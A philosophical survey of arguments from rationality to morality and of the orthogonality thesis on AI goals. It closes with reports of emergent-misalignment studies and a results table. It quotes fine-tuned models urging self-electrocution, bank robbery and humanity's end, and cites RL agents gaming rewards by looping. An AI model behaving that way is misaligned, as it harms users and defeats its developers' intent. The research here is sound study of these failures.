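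Kant thought that a free will must act on a law, but that nothing outside the will could impose this law without making the will unfree. The will's principle therefore only has to have the form of a law, and Korsgaard calls this requirement the categorical imperative. She admits that it is easy to satisfy. A person who does whatever she feels like has a law, though it covers only the desire of the moment. An egoist has a law that covers the interests of her whole life. The moral law is more demanding, because it allows only principles that all rational beings could agree to act on together. As far as this argument goes, a poisoner can break the moral law without being inconsistent.

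The rest of the argument depends on what Korsgaard calls a practical identity. This is a description under which a person values herself, such as being someone's mother, a doctor or a citizen of France. Practical identities give people reasons and obligations. For example, a psychiatrist who values being one will keep her patients' secrets. In outline, the argument is:

1. A person who reflects can act only on what she takes to be a reason.
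2. What she takes to be a reason depends on her practical identities.
3. She could give up many of these identities, but she needs at least one, because without any she would have no reasons and could not act. She needs one because she is human, which here means that she chooses her ends by reflection.
4. So if she takes anything to be a reason, she must value her own humanity.
5. (Contested) She must therefore value humanity in everyone.

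The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) gives the example of a mafioso who values himself as a member of his organisation but cannot justify what he does for it by universal principles. On Korsgaard's view, he therefore fails as a rational agent.

Critics have also attacked the fourth step, arguing that a condition of value need not be valuable itself. Nobody could value a painting without oxygen, but it does not follow that oxygen is valuable for its own sake. In *Valuing Our Humanity*, Korsgaard (2021) replaces her general principle about conditions with the claim that to value a person just is to treat that person's interests and choices as worth promoting or respecting. Each of us treats our own interests this way only because they are ours, so each of us already values herself.

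This is a better argument, but it assumes that people regard what they pursue as good. The poisoner may want the money without thinking it would be a good thing for her to have it. Korsgaard would answer that a reflective person can't act on a desire she does not endorse. Hume would have asked why not, since in his view only another desire could stop her.

### From my humanity to anyone's

Korsgaard accepts that consistency alone does not require someone who values her own humanity to value everyone's. Consistency may require the poisoner to grant that her uncle's humanity gives him reasons to stay alive, just as hers gives her reasons to get rich. But his reasons could still be reasons only for him. Similarly, each of two chess players can see that the other has a reason to win without having any reason to help.

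She therefore argues that reasons cannot be private in this way, and she bases the argument on Wittgenstein's discussion of private language. Suppose someone invents a word for a sensation that nobody else could ever identify, even in principle. Whenever she feels like using the word, she will seem to be right, so there is no difference between using it correctly and using it incorrectly. A word has a meaning only if its user can get it wrong. Korsgaard applies this to reasons:

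1. To call something a reason for an action is to say that one should do the action because of it, and a person can fail to do what she should.
2. A standard that a person can fail to meet cannot be private in principle. However she binds herself to it, she could bind someone else in the same way.
3. So reasons, like meanings, are things that people can share.
4. (Contested) So other people's reasons have a claim on me, and I need a special reason to ignore them.

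Korsgaard supports the last step with examples of how hard it is to ignore other people. If we know a language, we can hardly hear it as mere noise. If the uncle calls his niece's name, she can walk on, but she will be ignoring him. If he catches her with the arsenic and asks how she would like it if someone did that to her, she will realise that she would resent it, and resentment involves thinking that the other person ought to stop. This "ought" would come from her being a person, and he is a person too, so she would have to conclude that she ought to stop. Korsgaard thinks the niece could escape this conclusion only by failing to hear his words as words.

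She also describes a student and a teacher looking for a time to meet. The teacher has to finish a letter and go home, so they settle on three o'clock the next day. We would naturally say that they reasoned together and reached one decision. If reasons were private, each would have had to work out separately what to do and announce the result, until their announcements happened to match.

These examples show that people can and often do share reasons, but not that they must. An army that deciphers the enemy's orders understands what the enemy's soldiers have reason to do, and uses this knowledge to defeat them. The poisoner can understand her uncle's reasons in the same way. She may resent being poisoned herself, but she could also regard another poisoner as a danger to avoid rather than as someone breaking an obligation.

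In her 2021 essay, Korsgaard returns to the question of why someone could not value only his own humanity. She thinks anyone who asks this is treating humanity as a property like intelligence, which a person might protect and develop in herself without caring about anyone else's. But if my citizenship gives me a vote, I must accept that yours gives you one, and Korsgaard reads Kant as treating humanity like citizenship. On this reading, when a person treats her ends as good, she claims the standing to decide what is worth pursuing. She claims it because she is rational, so she must recognise the same standing in every other rational being.

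The comparison answers the question only if the poisoner claims such a standing, and he can act without claiming it, just as a burglar can take silver without claiming to own it. Citizens also have their votes under an existing law that applies to all of them, but the dispute is over whether any such law applies to all rational beings.

Onora O'Neill, another Kantian, tries to derive morality without arguing that people must value their own humanity. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes her view, others must be able to follow a person's reasoning, because people depend on one another and nothing coordinates them in advance. A group of agents can't coherently adopt a principle that destroys the agency of some of its members, and O'Neill uses this to derive prohibitions on harming, coercing and deceiving. The poisoner could not offer her principle to her uncle for adoption,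 but she doesn't want to, and her plan works only if he never hears of it. O'Neill needs the premise that a principle gives no one a reason unless everyone could adopt it, which is close to what the poisoner denies.

### Gewirth's argument from needs to rights

Alan Gewirth, in *Reason and Morality* (1978), starts from what every agent needs. Each step is something that an agent must accept from her own point of view:

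1. I act for purposes that I regard as good enough to pursue.
2. Whatever my purposes are, I need freedom and well-being to achieve them, so I must regard these as necessary goods.
3. (Contested) So I must hold that I have a right to freedom and well-being.
4. I hold this because I am an agent with purposes.
5. So I must grant the same right to every other agent with purposes.

The conclusion is Gewirth's Principle of Generic Consistency, which requires agents to respect the freedom and well-being of others as well as their own. According to *Foundations of Ethical Rationalism* (1994), a dissertation that defends the theory, the central claim is that any rational agent who denies the principle contradicts itself.

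A Humean can accept much of the second step. If a person has reason to take the necessary means to her ends, and some means are necessary to every end, then she has reason to want those means whatever her ends are. A poisoner needs freedom to buy arsenic, just as a doctor needs it to visit patients. Even someone whose only aim is to kill himself must stay alive long enough to do it, but he does not need to live any longer than that, so the argument does not give everyone a reason to want a long life.

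The standard objection is that needing something is different from having a right to it. If I have a right to my freedom, it is wrong for other people to take it away. The poisoner could say that she needs her freedom and will fight anyone who tries to arrest her, but that the police have no duty to leave her alone. She would then be claiming no right for herself, so consistency would not require her to grant one to her uncle.

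Beyleveld (1991) classified the published criticisms of Gewirth and tested them against a detailed reconstruction of the argument. He contends that critics resist it because they misunderstand its method. On this reading, Gewirth was asking what an agent must think about her needs while she is acting, to avoid contradicting her view of herself as an agent, rather than trying to show that needs create rights. An agent who regards freedom as indispensable can't be neutral about losing it, so from her own point of view she must hold that others ought not to interfere. This "ought" initially expresses only her own interests, and it becomes moral when she sees that every other agent can make the same claim.

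This defence answers the charge that Gewirth confused needs with rights, but it leaves a gap at the next step. Suppose the poisoner agrees that, given her interests, the police ought not to arrest her. By the same reasoning, she must accept that, given her uncle's interests, she ought not to poison him. She can accept this without caring, because his interests are not hers. If "ought" instead meant that others had a reason to leave her alone whatever their own interests, she would have to grant the same to her uncle, but then she would have no need to make the claim. Gewirth's argument seems to require a single "ought" that her own interests commit her to claiming and that also gives others a reason whatever their interests. Korsgaard had the same difficulty in moving from one person's reasons to another's, and she tried to overcome it by denying that reasons are private.

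In 2014 the computer scientist András Kornai argued that, if someone could formally show that Gewirth's argument is conclusive, artificial agents at least as autonomous and rational as people would have to behave morally.

### Smith on what everyone would want

Michael Smith's argument in *The Moral Problem* (1994) is about the desires a person would have after ideal reflection. It relies on a demanding notion of coherence, on which desires must not only avoid conflict but also support one another. Someone who wants to help her sister, her neighbour and a stranger on the train might find that a general desire to help people unifies and explains these desires. If another of her desires does not fit, she may have grounds for giving it up. In outline, Smith argues as follows:

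1. A person has reason to do what she would want herself to do if she were fully rational.
2. She would be fully rational if she had all the relevant true beliefs, no false ones, and a maximally coherent and unified set of desires.
3. (Contested) All fully rational people would have the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances.
4. So there are reasons that apply to everyone, and if moral requirements are among them, anyone who reflected ideally would want to be moral.

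Smith gives some reasons for expecting this convergence. People argue about morality as if they could reach agreement, and they would have little reason to do so if their desires simply differed. Argument has also helped end some deep disagreements, such as those over slavery. Where disagreement persists, the explanation is often that some people have false beliefs, defer to an authority they have never questioned, or would lose money if they changed their minds.

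This is evidence about human beings, who share a biology and need many of the same things. Smith needs a conclusion about every possible rational agent, and kind desires are no easier to unify than cruel ones. Someone who wants to harm her sister, her neighbour and a stranger on the train can unify these desires equally well with a general desire to harm people. Caligula, who has a single aim, may even have more unified desires than kind people, who tend to care about several separate things, such as their friends, hobbies and favourite charities.

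The relabelling test shows that Smith needs more than a procedure that makes preferences coherent based only on how they fit together. If such a procedure turns an agent's preferences into a final ranking E, then swapping two outcomes in those preferences must swap the same two outcomes in E. But if everyone ends up with the same final ranking, that ranking must stay the same under every swap. Only a ranking that places all outcomes equally does so, which means that agents could converge through this procedure only by becoming indifferent between all outcomes.

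So convergence can lead to morality only if knowledge changes what people want. Learning what pain is like would have to turn people against causing it, whatever they wanted at the start. But a skilled torturer seems to know what pain is like and causes it anyway.

Smith later tried to derive moral desires from the nature of agency. In 2013, he described an ideal agent as one who is as good as possible at knowing the world and satisfying her desires in it. Such an agent has to rely on herself at other times, so she must want not to interfere with her own later thinking. Smith extends this to other people, arguing that an ideal agent wants to help all agents and not to interfere with them. The step from oneself to others is again contested, because the poisoner depends on her own good judgment on the evening of the murder in a way that she does not depend on her uncle's.

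### Street on where each agent starts

Sharon Street agrees with Korsgaard that nothing is valuable independently of anyone's valuing it. Both are constructivists, who hold that truths about reasons depend on what agents would accept from their own practical points of view. But Street thinks reflection can only work with the values a person already has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her view that the content of an agent's reasons depends on "particular, contingently given, evaluative starting points". A poisoner who also loves her family may discover on reflection that she has most reason to leave her uncle alone, but if she cares only about money, she may only find reason to change her method.

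This means, contrary to Smith, that two agents who know all the facts and have perfectly coherent values can still want different things. Street thinks that people's reasons are similar to the extent that their values and circumstances are. She does not find this alarming, and points out that love is contingent too, yet people find it no less compelling. Michael Bratman objects that love's power to move someone differs from its authority over what she should do.

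Street objects to Korsgaard's claim that an agent must value her own humanity. The claim might mean that every agent has a reason to do so, independent of what she values, but a constructivist can't appeal to such reasons. Or it might be true by definition, just as a parent must have children. But the definition of "parent" gives a childless person no reason to have a child, and the definition of "agent" likewise gives nobody a reason to value her humanity.

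A Kantian can reply that some reasons arise from the agent's own point of view without being mere truths about words. Street accepts that people who value an end have reason to take the necessary means to it. She should therefore accept that they have reason to secure whatever they need to achieve any end at all. This reply seems to succeed, but it justifies only reasons for each agent to protect her own life and freedom. Street can accept these and still deny that all agents have reasons to be moral.

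Some positions fall between Street's and Korsgaard's. J. David Velleman, like Street, allows that the norms of agency may favour morality without requiring it. For instance, people who have to explain themselves to one another every day will find some kinds of life easier to make sense of than others, and cruelty may be harder to fit in. James Lenman, another Humean constructivist, thinks that a community can rule out torture for fun by deliberating. On his view, someone like Caligula represents a political collapse, not a defect in anyone's reflection.

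In later work Street explored whether ethics could be objective after all, because every agent faces the same problem and morality is the best solution to it. The problem is that anyone who is attached to something can lose it. Drawing on Buddhist thought, she suggests that a person can escape this by identifying with pure awareness, a point of view that belongs to no one in particular and has nothing to lose. The result is an ethics of compassion that doesn't use the ideas of right, wrong and obligation. It would apply to agents with very different values, but only if each minded the prospect of loss enough to give up her own point of view, and someone like Caligula might prefer to keep losing victims and finding new ones.

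### The shmagent

David Enoch's objection applies to every version of constitutivism. Suppose Korsgaard is right that nobody can act without trying to make herself into a unified agent. In a 2006 article, Enoch imagined someone who replies that he does not care about being an agent. "I am perfectly happy being a shmagent", he says, meaning something very like an agent that lacks the aim agents must have and performs "shmactions" instead of actions. Unless he has a reason to be an agent, he seems free to ignore the rules of agency, just as someone who moves pieces around a board for fun can ignore the rules of chess. If he has such a reason, constitutivists have not explained where it comes from.

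Ferrero replies that agency differs from chess in two ways. First, agency covers more, since anyone who plays chess is also acting, and so is anyone who stops playing to do something else. Second, we can't assess agency from outside it. A chess player can consider whether to continue a game without making a move, but someone who considers whether to go on being an agent is weighing reasons, which is what agents do. Ferrero calls this second feature closure and credits Velleman with some of the clearest statements of it.

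Ferrero grants that people can stop being agents, for example by falling asleep or choosing to die. But a person deciding whether to kill herself is still looking for a good enough reason, and if she decides to do it, she still has to choose means that will work. Enoch's shmagent is supposed to reject the standards of agency altogether. Yet he already follows them if he argues with us and demands reasons, and if he doesn't, he has raised no challenge that needs an answer.

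Ferrero also argues that Enoch's objection would lead to a regress. If we had to justify agency from some wider standpoint, someone could refuse to adopt that standpoint too, and so on without end. A constitutivist can take this as a sign that the demand for a justification was misguided, while Enoch can take it as further evidence that no activity creates binding norms just by having rules.

Enoch grants that people may be unable to avoid being agents, but argues that being unable to avoid something does not give us a reason to do it well. A prisoner whose guards made her play chess all day could still ask why she should try to win. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* answers that the nature of agency can give agents reasons even if there is no reason to be an agent. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) argues that philosophers on both sides have overestimated the objection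 because they have misunderstood where the authority of agency's norm comes from.

Ferrero's reply is strongest when agency requires very little. By agency he means the capacity to act in response to reasons, and to ask for and give reasons. This is hard to escape, at least for anyone who joins the argument. But he argues only that agency is inescapable and does not try to derive moral norms from it. The poisoner is an agent in this sense, since she can weigh reasons and could explain her plan to an accomplice. If we also require an agent to value everyone's humanity, morality follows, but agency becomes much easier to escape.

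This difficulty matters more to someone worried about Caligula than whether a shmagent could take part in a philosophical discussion. If real agency requires respect for others, then Caligula isn't an agent and is only shmacting, but he still gives orders, sets traps and checks that the dungeon door is locked, so he is no less dangerous to his victims.

### Whether an agent has to be unified

Korsgaard connects morality with integrity in the literal sense of being one thing. She thinks a person who betrays her deepest practical identity loses herself, and acting on principles holds a person together. In *Segmented Agency*, Millgram (2013) observes that most philosophers of action hold some version of this view. They picture an agent as someone who combines her goals and judgments into a single consistent pattern and acts on it. They regard disunity as a defect because they think a person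 who isn't unified must fall apart.

Millgram takes Michael Bratman's theory as the best example. For Bratman, a person's policies about what to count as a reason unify her as an agent over time. A hiring committee might decide to give a lot of weight to an applicant's field and none to seniority, and an individual can adopt similar policies for her own decisions. Because these policies last for years and govern her other plans, they represent where she stands. When she acts on a desire that she has a policy of counting as a reason, the desire is fully her own.

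Millgram thinks that human agency is instead segmented. People are serial hyperspecialists, who master one way of life with its own standards and later move to another. A dancer might become a tax lawyer after 15 years, and by the standards of either career the other could look like a waste of time. Millgram thinks that people need to be able to face up to the discovery that their deepest policies were completely wrong and choose a new way of living. If those policies made the dancer who she was, she could not do this, because she would have only those policies to choose by.

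If he is right, a person can change her fundamental values without ceasing to be an agent, and a threat to her unity does not necessarily threaten her agency. This weakens the part of Korsgaard's argument that depends on integrity. It does less damage to Gewirth's argument, which concerns only what someone must accept while pursuing a purpose, because the dancer pursues purposes in both careers.

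### What each argument adds to coherence

Each of these arguments needs a premise beyond the coherence of one agent's attitudes. The table lists that premise for each argument and how someone with coherent preferences could resist it.

| Argument | What it adds to coherence | How a coherent villain could resist |
|---|---|---|
| Korsgaard | Other people's reasons have a claim on me | Treat their reasons as information about what they will do |
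| O'Neill | A principle gives reasons only if everyone could adopt it | Act on a plan that works only if others don't know of it |
| Gewirth | I must claim a right to whatever I need in order to act | Defend what he needs without claiming a right to it |
| Smith | Full information and unified desires lead everyone to want the same things | Learn all the facts and still want what he wanted before |

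No purely formal requirement on preferences could replace these additions, because a requirement that Caligula violated and his benevolent opposite met would fail the relabelling test. A constitutivist can accept this and say that the extra requirement comes from the nature of acting for reasons, so an observer who applies it is working out who counts as an agent, not expressing a taste for kindness. But to find out whether Caligula is an agent in this sense, the observer has to check whether his preferences fit together and also decide whether someone who ignores other people's reasons can be acting for reasons of his own.

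## How the orthogonality thesis is stated and defended

Someone who worries about what a powerful machine might do needs to know whether a machine can be very good at getting what it wants and still want something terrible. They can leave open whether it acts for reasons.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued for what he called the orthogonality thesis. He described intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary," meaning that either can change without the other changing. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, not as a means. Bostrom then put the thesis more cautiously, writing that "in principle" an agent with "more or less any level of intelligence" could have "more or less any final goal." He imagined machines whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculate the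 digits of pi forever, or make as many paperclips as possible.

The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and a system may need some intelligence before its goals can guide its decisions at all. A highly intelligent system that urgently wanted to become stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The phrase "in principle" is a larger concession, because it limits the thesis to what is logically possible, as Bostrom explains in a footnote. It might still be hard to give a superintelligent machine (one far better than people at almost every kind of thinking) any particular goal, including one we would like it to have.

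### Intelligence as skill at choosing means

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly instrumental rationality, or skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. His defence depends heavily on this definition. Parfit thought it irrational not to care about pain on future Tuesdays. Bostrom does not dispute this, but points out that a man with this attitude could still be excellent at planning, and so highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense. The thesis can therefore be true even if bad goals are irrational. A moral rationalist who thinks that Caligula ignores decisive reasons can accept it as easily as a follower of Hume can.

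*Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012), a blog post, calls this "a dubious definitional game". It argues that planning well requires accurate beliefs, presumably including moral ones, and that someone really good at planning might be unable to stay indifferent to his own Tuesdays. The post admits that the second point is hard to settle in the abstract, and Chappell's version of the man, whose preferences are the same all week, seems able to plan without difficulty.

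The complaint about beliefs is partly right. A machine that makes paperclips has to know about metal and about how people will react when it takes their metal. It may also have to know what people consider wrong. But it does not need an opinion about what really is wrong unless that affects the number of paperclips. Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* describes a paperclip maximiser that asks only factual questions, such as how many paperclips a plan would produce and which plan would produce the most. If it kills a person to use her atoms, it does not disagree with her about the value of her life, because it has never considered that question.

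Yudkowsky also thinks that little depends on the word "intelligent". A machine that can build a shell of solar collectors around a star is no less powerful if we refuse to call it intelligent. This seems right if the aim is to predict what the machine will do. But under the narrow definition, the thesis implies nothing about agents that are intelligent in some richer sense, and Müller and Cannon base an objection to arguments about AI risk on this gap.

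### Three ways to do without Hume

The blog post sets out the most natural objection to the thesis as an argument:

1. The more intelligent an agent is, the more accurate its beliefs are, including its moral beliefs.
2. An agent with accurate moral beliefs will be motivated to act on them.
3. So the more intelligent an agent is, the more likely it is to act on accurate moral beliefs.
4. Accurate moral beliefs forbid some goals.
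5. So the more intelligent an agent is, the less likely it is to have those goals.

Hume would have rejected the second step because he thought beliefs do not motivate anyone without a desire. Bostrom welcomes Hume's support but does not want to rely on such a disputed theory, so he describes three ways the thesis could be true even if some beliefs motivate by themselves.

The first is that other desires may be stronger. The poisoner's belief that murder is wrong might make her slightly reluctant to kill her uncle, while her desire for his money makes her very eager to. According to the blog post, it is doubtful that anything could reliably outweigh a moral belief, since such a belief is supposed to provide a decisive reason. But people can believe they have a decisive reason and still not act on it. Huckleberry Finn believed he ought to return Jim to his owner, but he didn't, because his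 affection for Jim was stronger.

The second is that an agent might never acquire the beliefs that motivate, however intelligent it is. The third is that someone might build a system that has nothing like beliefs or desires, yet steers the world very effectively towards some goal. Bostrom adds that this argument would work if such a system could be made to pursue any given goal. As the blog post points out, that condition more or less restates the thesis, so he needs a separate reason to think that such a system is possible.

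Bostrom gives a similar answer to people who believe in moral facts that move anyone who fully understands them. An agent might plan perfectly and still lack whatever ability full understanding requires. With enough study, a man with no sense of humour could predict exactly which jokes will make an audience laugh, and he could run a successful comedy club despite missing something about jokes. If moral understanding is like this, a machine could predict our moral judgments and use them against us without being moved by the moral facts.

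### Armstrong's argument from an ideal agent

Bostrom defends the thesis mostly by answering objections. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, argues for it directly, but first admits that it is false taken literally, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. An agent that wants to be much less efficient, or to impress people who want it to be less efficient, will not stay efficient for long, and it is hard to see how it could have become efficient. An agent might also want to prove a mathematical statement designed so that a more intelligent version of itself could not prove it.

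Armstrong excludes goals like these, as well as goals too complex to use, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe or twenty years to check. He allows impossible goals. A machine can try to disprove a basic rule of logic, and mathematicians have occasionally attempted the equivalent. Since one can always make an intelligent agent less intelligent, Armstrong only has to show that highly intelligent agents could have almost any of the remaining goals.

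He starts with AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter defined mathematically. AIXI receives a reward signal and does whatever will bring it the most reward. Leaving out the details, it picks the policy π with the highest expected reward R:

choose π to maximise E[R | π]

The same procedure works for every reward function R. Any measure of how far a goal has been achieved can serve as the reward, whether it is the number of paperclips made, patients cured or people poisoned. This makes AIXI an extreme example of what Armstrong and Mindermann later called a planner.

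No computer could run AIXI, so this shows only that intelligence and goals are independent in agents that nobody can build. Armstrong therefore imagines asking an agent like AIXI to design a realistic machine that would pursue the agent's goal in our world. With unlimited intelligence, the agent would design the most effective machine possible. That machine could exist, so the argument does not depend on the designer being possible.

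According to Armstrong, anyone who denies the thesis must hold that for some goal G, no efficient real-world machine could pursue G. She must then also accept that:

- A designer with goal G and unlimited time, intelligence and resources would fail to make one.
- A human society would fail too, even with a million years, huge resources and a strong motive.
- No system of rewards could train an intelligent machine to pursue G.
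- No evolutionary pressure could produce an intelligent creature that pursued G.

Armstrong suggests a reason the human society might design the machine. A powerful being could credibly threaten to destroy everyone unless they designed it. The being could also promise never to switch it on, so that nobody would have a moral objection.

This argument is less conclusive than it looks, because no designer, however intelligent, can find a machine that is impossible. Someone who thinks that no efficient machine could pursue G already expects AIXI's project to fail. Armstrong acknowledges that the other claims follow from the first and illustrate how strong it is. Still, they make it harder to deny the first claim without explaining what would go wrong. If the society can build a machine that plans brilliantly to cure people, it is hard to see why it could never build one that plans as well to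 make paperclips.

Armstrong also argues from the possibility of an oracle, a superintelligent machine that accurately answers questions about what would happen if someone took a given action. If people built one, they could connect it to an ordinary machine with goal G, which would query the oracle about each available action and choose the one that best achieved G. Together, the two machines would pursue G with the oracle's intelligence. Someone who denies the orthogonality thesis would have to claim that nobody could build an accurate oracle, or that it would refuse to answer some questioners.

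Armstrong also argues from human psychology. A machine could presumably have any goal that a human has had, and human goals range from those of saints to those of serial killers. People will pursue an even wider range of goals as a means to something else. Some have competently organised the logistics of genocide for a salary. Armstrong suggests building both the employer and the employee into one program, with a simple part that measures progress towards G and an intelligent part that works for the simple part's approval. The whole program would then pursue G.

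AIXI's goals are narrower than these examples suggest. Yudkowsky notes that a computable version of AIXI can care only about its sensory input, such as a reward signal, and could not easily be adapted to care about diamonds in the outside world. So AIXI is stronger evidence that agents can pursue any signal than that they can pursue any state of the world. Yudkowsky does not think this threatens the thesis, which requires only that for each goal, some possible agent has it, not that every design can have every goal.

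### What convergence on morality would need

Some people expect intelligent machines to become moral without anyone making them so. *Against Coercion* (2026) suggests that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, there is "a decent chance" that humans and AI will come to share moral values. On this view, a genuine moral agent would follow those truths whether or not its designers wanted it to.

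Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, lists three things that would have to be true:

- Moral realism: there are objective facts about what is right and wrong.
- Moral cognitivism, in the sense Häggström gives it: any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn these facts.
- Moral internalism, in a strong form: any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows these facts will be compelled to act on them.

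He calls the combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. A defender of the orthogonality thesis has to reject only one of the claims. Followers of Hume, for example, can grant the first two and reject the third.

Rejecting the first link means denying that there are moral facts, which many philosophers would resist. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* cites a 2020 survey in which 65 percent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism. Only 41 percent accepted or leaned towards internalism, including people who hold weaker forms of it. If the two views were unrelated, about 27 percent would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real figure is probably lower.

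Bostrom's machine with a missing ability is a counterexample to the second link. It is superb at planning but may be unable to learn the moral facts or to understand them fully.

The third link is the easiest to attack. Häggström imagines a machine whose only goal is to win at the board game Go. It might work out that killing everyone would violate the Ten Commandments many times over, and go ahead anyway because it cares only about Go. If the Ten Commandments were also the objectively true morality, the machine could know that too, and an internalist would have to explain why knowing it would make the machine stop. Dung points out that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from goals, not from moral reasoning. A superintelligent machine might write better papers on ethics than any human and still not care about doing what they recommend.

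Strong internalists reply that nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without being motivated to do it. Dung answers that this is a claim about what counts as a moral judgment. Internalists allow that there could be a professor of ethics who gives excellent moral advice and feels no inclination to follow it, but they say she does not really mean words like "ought", or lacks the concepts behind them. They would have to say the same about a machine that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, which Dung does not find comforting.

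Dung's answer works against internalism understood as a claim about concepts. Someone might instead hold that grasping the moral facts causes any mind to change its goals. That would conflict with the thesis, but it is a claim about how minds work and needs its own evidence. The skilled torturer is some evidence against it, if he understands what he is doing.

Even if all three links held, people might not be safe. Häggström cites Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* (2014), which considers what might happen if the true morality told us to produce as much pleasure as possible. A machine that followed this morality might turn all available matter, including us, into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which the machine gets nearly the whole accessible universe but leaves us the Milky Way.

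### Possible, no harder, or likely

The arguments so far support the claim that, for almost any goal, there could be a very intelligent agent that pursues it. Yudkowsky calls this the weak form of the thesis. His strong form adds that there is "no extra difficulty" in making such an agent beyond that of achieving the goal itself.

To explain the difference, he imagines aliens who offer us a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We would have no special trouble working out how to make many, and we would remember to grow food and do useful research along the way. According to the strong form, a machine that wants paperclips for their own sake could do at least as well as we would for the money. Goals that no one could achieve, such as having a number of apples that is both odd and even, don't count against this claim.

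The weak form could be true and the strong form false. Suppose a machine could keep wanting paperclips only if it failed to notice how pointless they were, and whatever caused this failure also made it worse at science. Paperclip maximisers would then be possible, but other machines would outdo them. Dung reports a suggestion by Peter Railton that could have a similar result. Railton thinks that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may have a common basis, so that one could not easily remove the second ability without damaging the first.

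Armstrong's argument from AIXI does not rule this out, because the machine that an unlimited designer produced for goal G might be much more complicated than an equally capable machine with a kinder goal. The oracle argument comes closer to ruling it out, since the same oracle could serve any goal. Yudkowsky adds that the existing mathematical descriptions of ideal agents, including some agents that can reason about and modify themselves, all leave the choice of utility function open. But these agents need an impractical amount of computing power, and practical ones might allow less choice.

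Yudkowsky reports that Paul Christiano takes seriously the possibility that only some goals can remain stable in powerful machines that people could actually build, for example because training can check only goals about what the machine senses. The strong form of the orthogonality thesis would then be false, but this would not be good news, because goals that are friendly to people might be among the unstable ones.

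Neither form implies that bad goals are likely. Yudkowsky argues for the thesis partly from the number of possible minds. If a mind takes a million bits to describe, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, and each is another chance that at least one wants paperclips. This is a weak argument even for possibility, because a huge set need not contain a member of a given kind. There are infinitely many numbers, for example, but none is the largest prime. The argument gives no reason to think bad goals are likely, because nobody builds machines by picking minds at random. Companies choose what to train their systems on and test them before selling them.

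Whether bad goals are likely therefore depends on how people make machines. Bostrom thought in 2012 that it would be easier to build a machine with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, than one with humanlike values. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that we cannot assume superintelligent machines would understand morality or human instructions poorly. It cites evidence that language models already understand morality well and are less prone to exploit badly stated goals as a result. This does not answer Dung, who distinguishes understanding morality from caring about it. But a machine that is already trying to do what people ask will make fewer disastrous mistakes if it understands what they mean.

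### Training on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour broadly

Dung finds some support for the orthogonality thesis in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximize a reward function that its developers specify. Developers can train the same kind of system on very different reward functions, as long as it earns rewards often enough to learn. Some systems have become extremely good at earning points in video games by exploiting a loophole, for example by moving in circles forever. It remains open whether a system's goals would be this unconstrained under every reward function that produces wide-ranging abilities.

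Language models provide a more surprising example. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Each of the 6,000 examples was a request for computer code with an answer that contained a security flaw. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) that the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, recommended violence as a way to make quick money, and called for the end of humanity. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment.

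In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the experiment and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned copies of the model on each set and tested them with 44 unrelated prompts, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, but the correct answers did not. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for ten ways to make money fast, its first suggestion was to rob a bank. Rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers had a similar effect.

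Wang and colleagues found patterns of activity inside GPT-4o that seem to correspond to kinds of character. The most important was active when the model processed the words of morally questionable people. Strengthening this pattern made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters from its training text, and that training it to give bad advice strengthens the villainous ones, so the model also takes on their other habits.

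The effect also occurs in models other than GPT-4o. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four smaller models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. After this training, between 17 and 35 percent of the models' answers to eight open-ended questions were misaligned, compared with less than 1 percent after training on good advice in the same fields.

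Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 sets of data and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They excluded test questions from the same field as the training data. For each kind of behaviour, they calculated how much of the possible increase had occurred:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceives people in 20 percent of its answers before training and 60 percent afterwards, the shift is 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5. The table gives each model's average shift and the change in its average score on three tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions. The last number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the numbers that training sets.

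| Model | Average shift towards bad behaviour | Change in ability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 |

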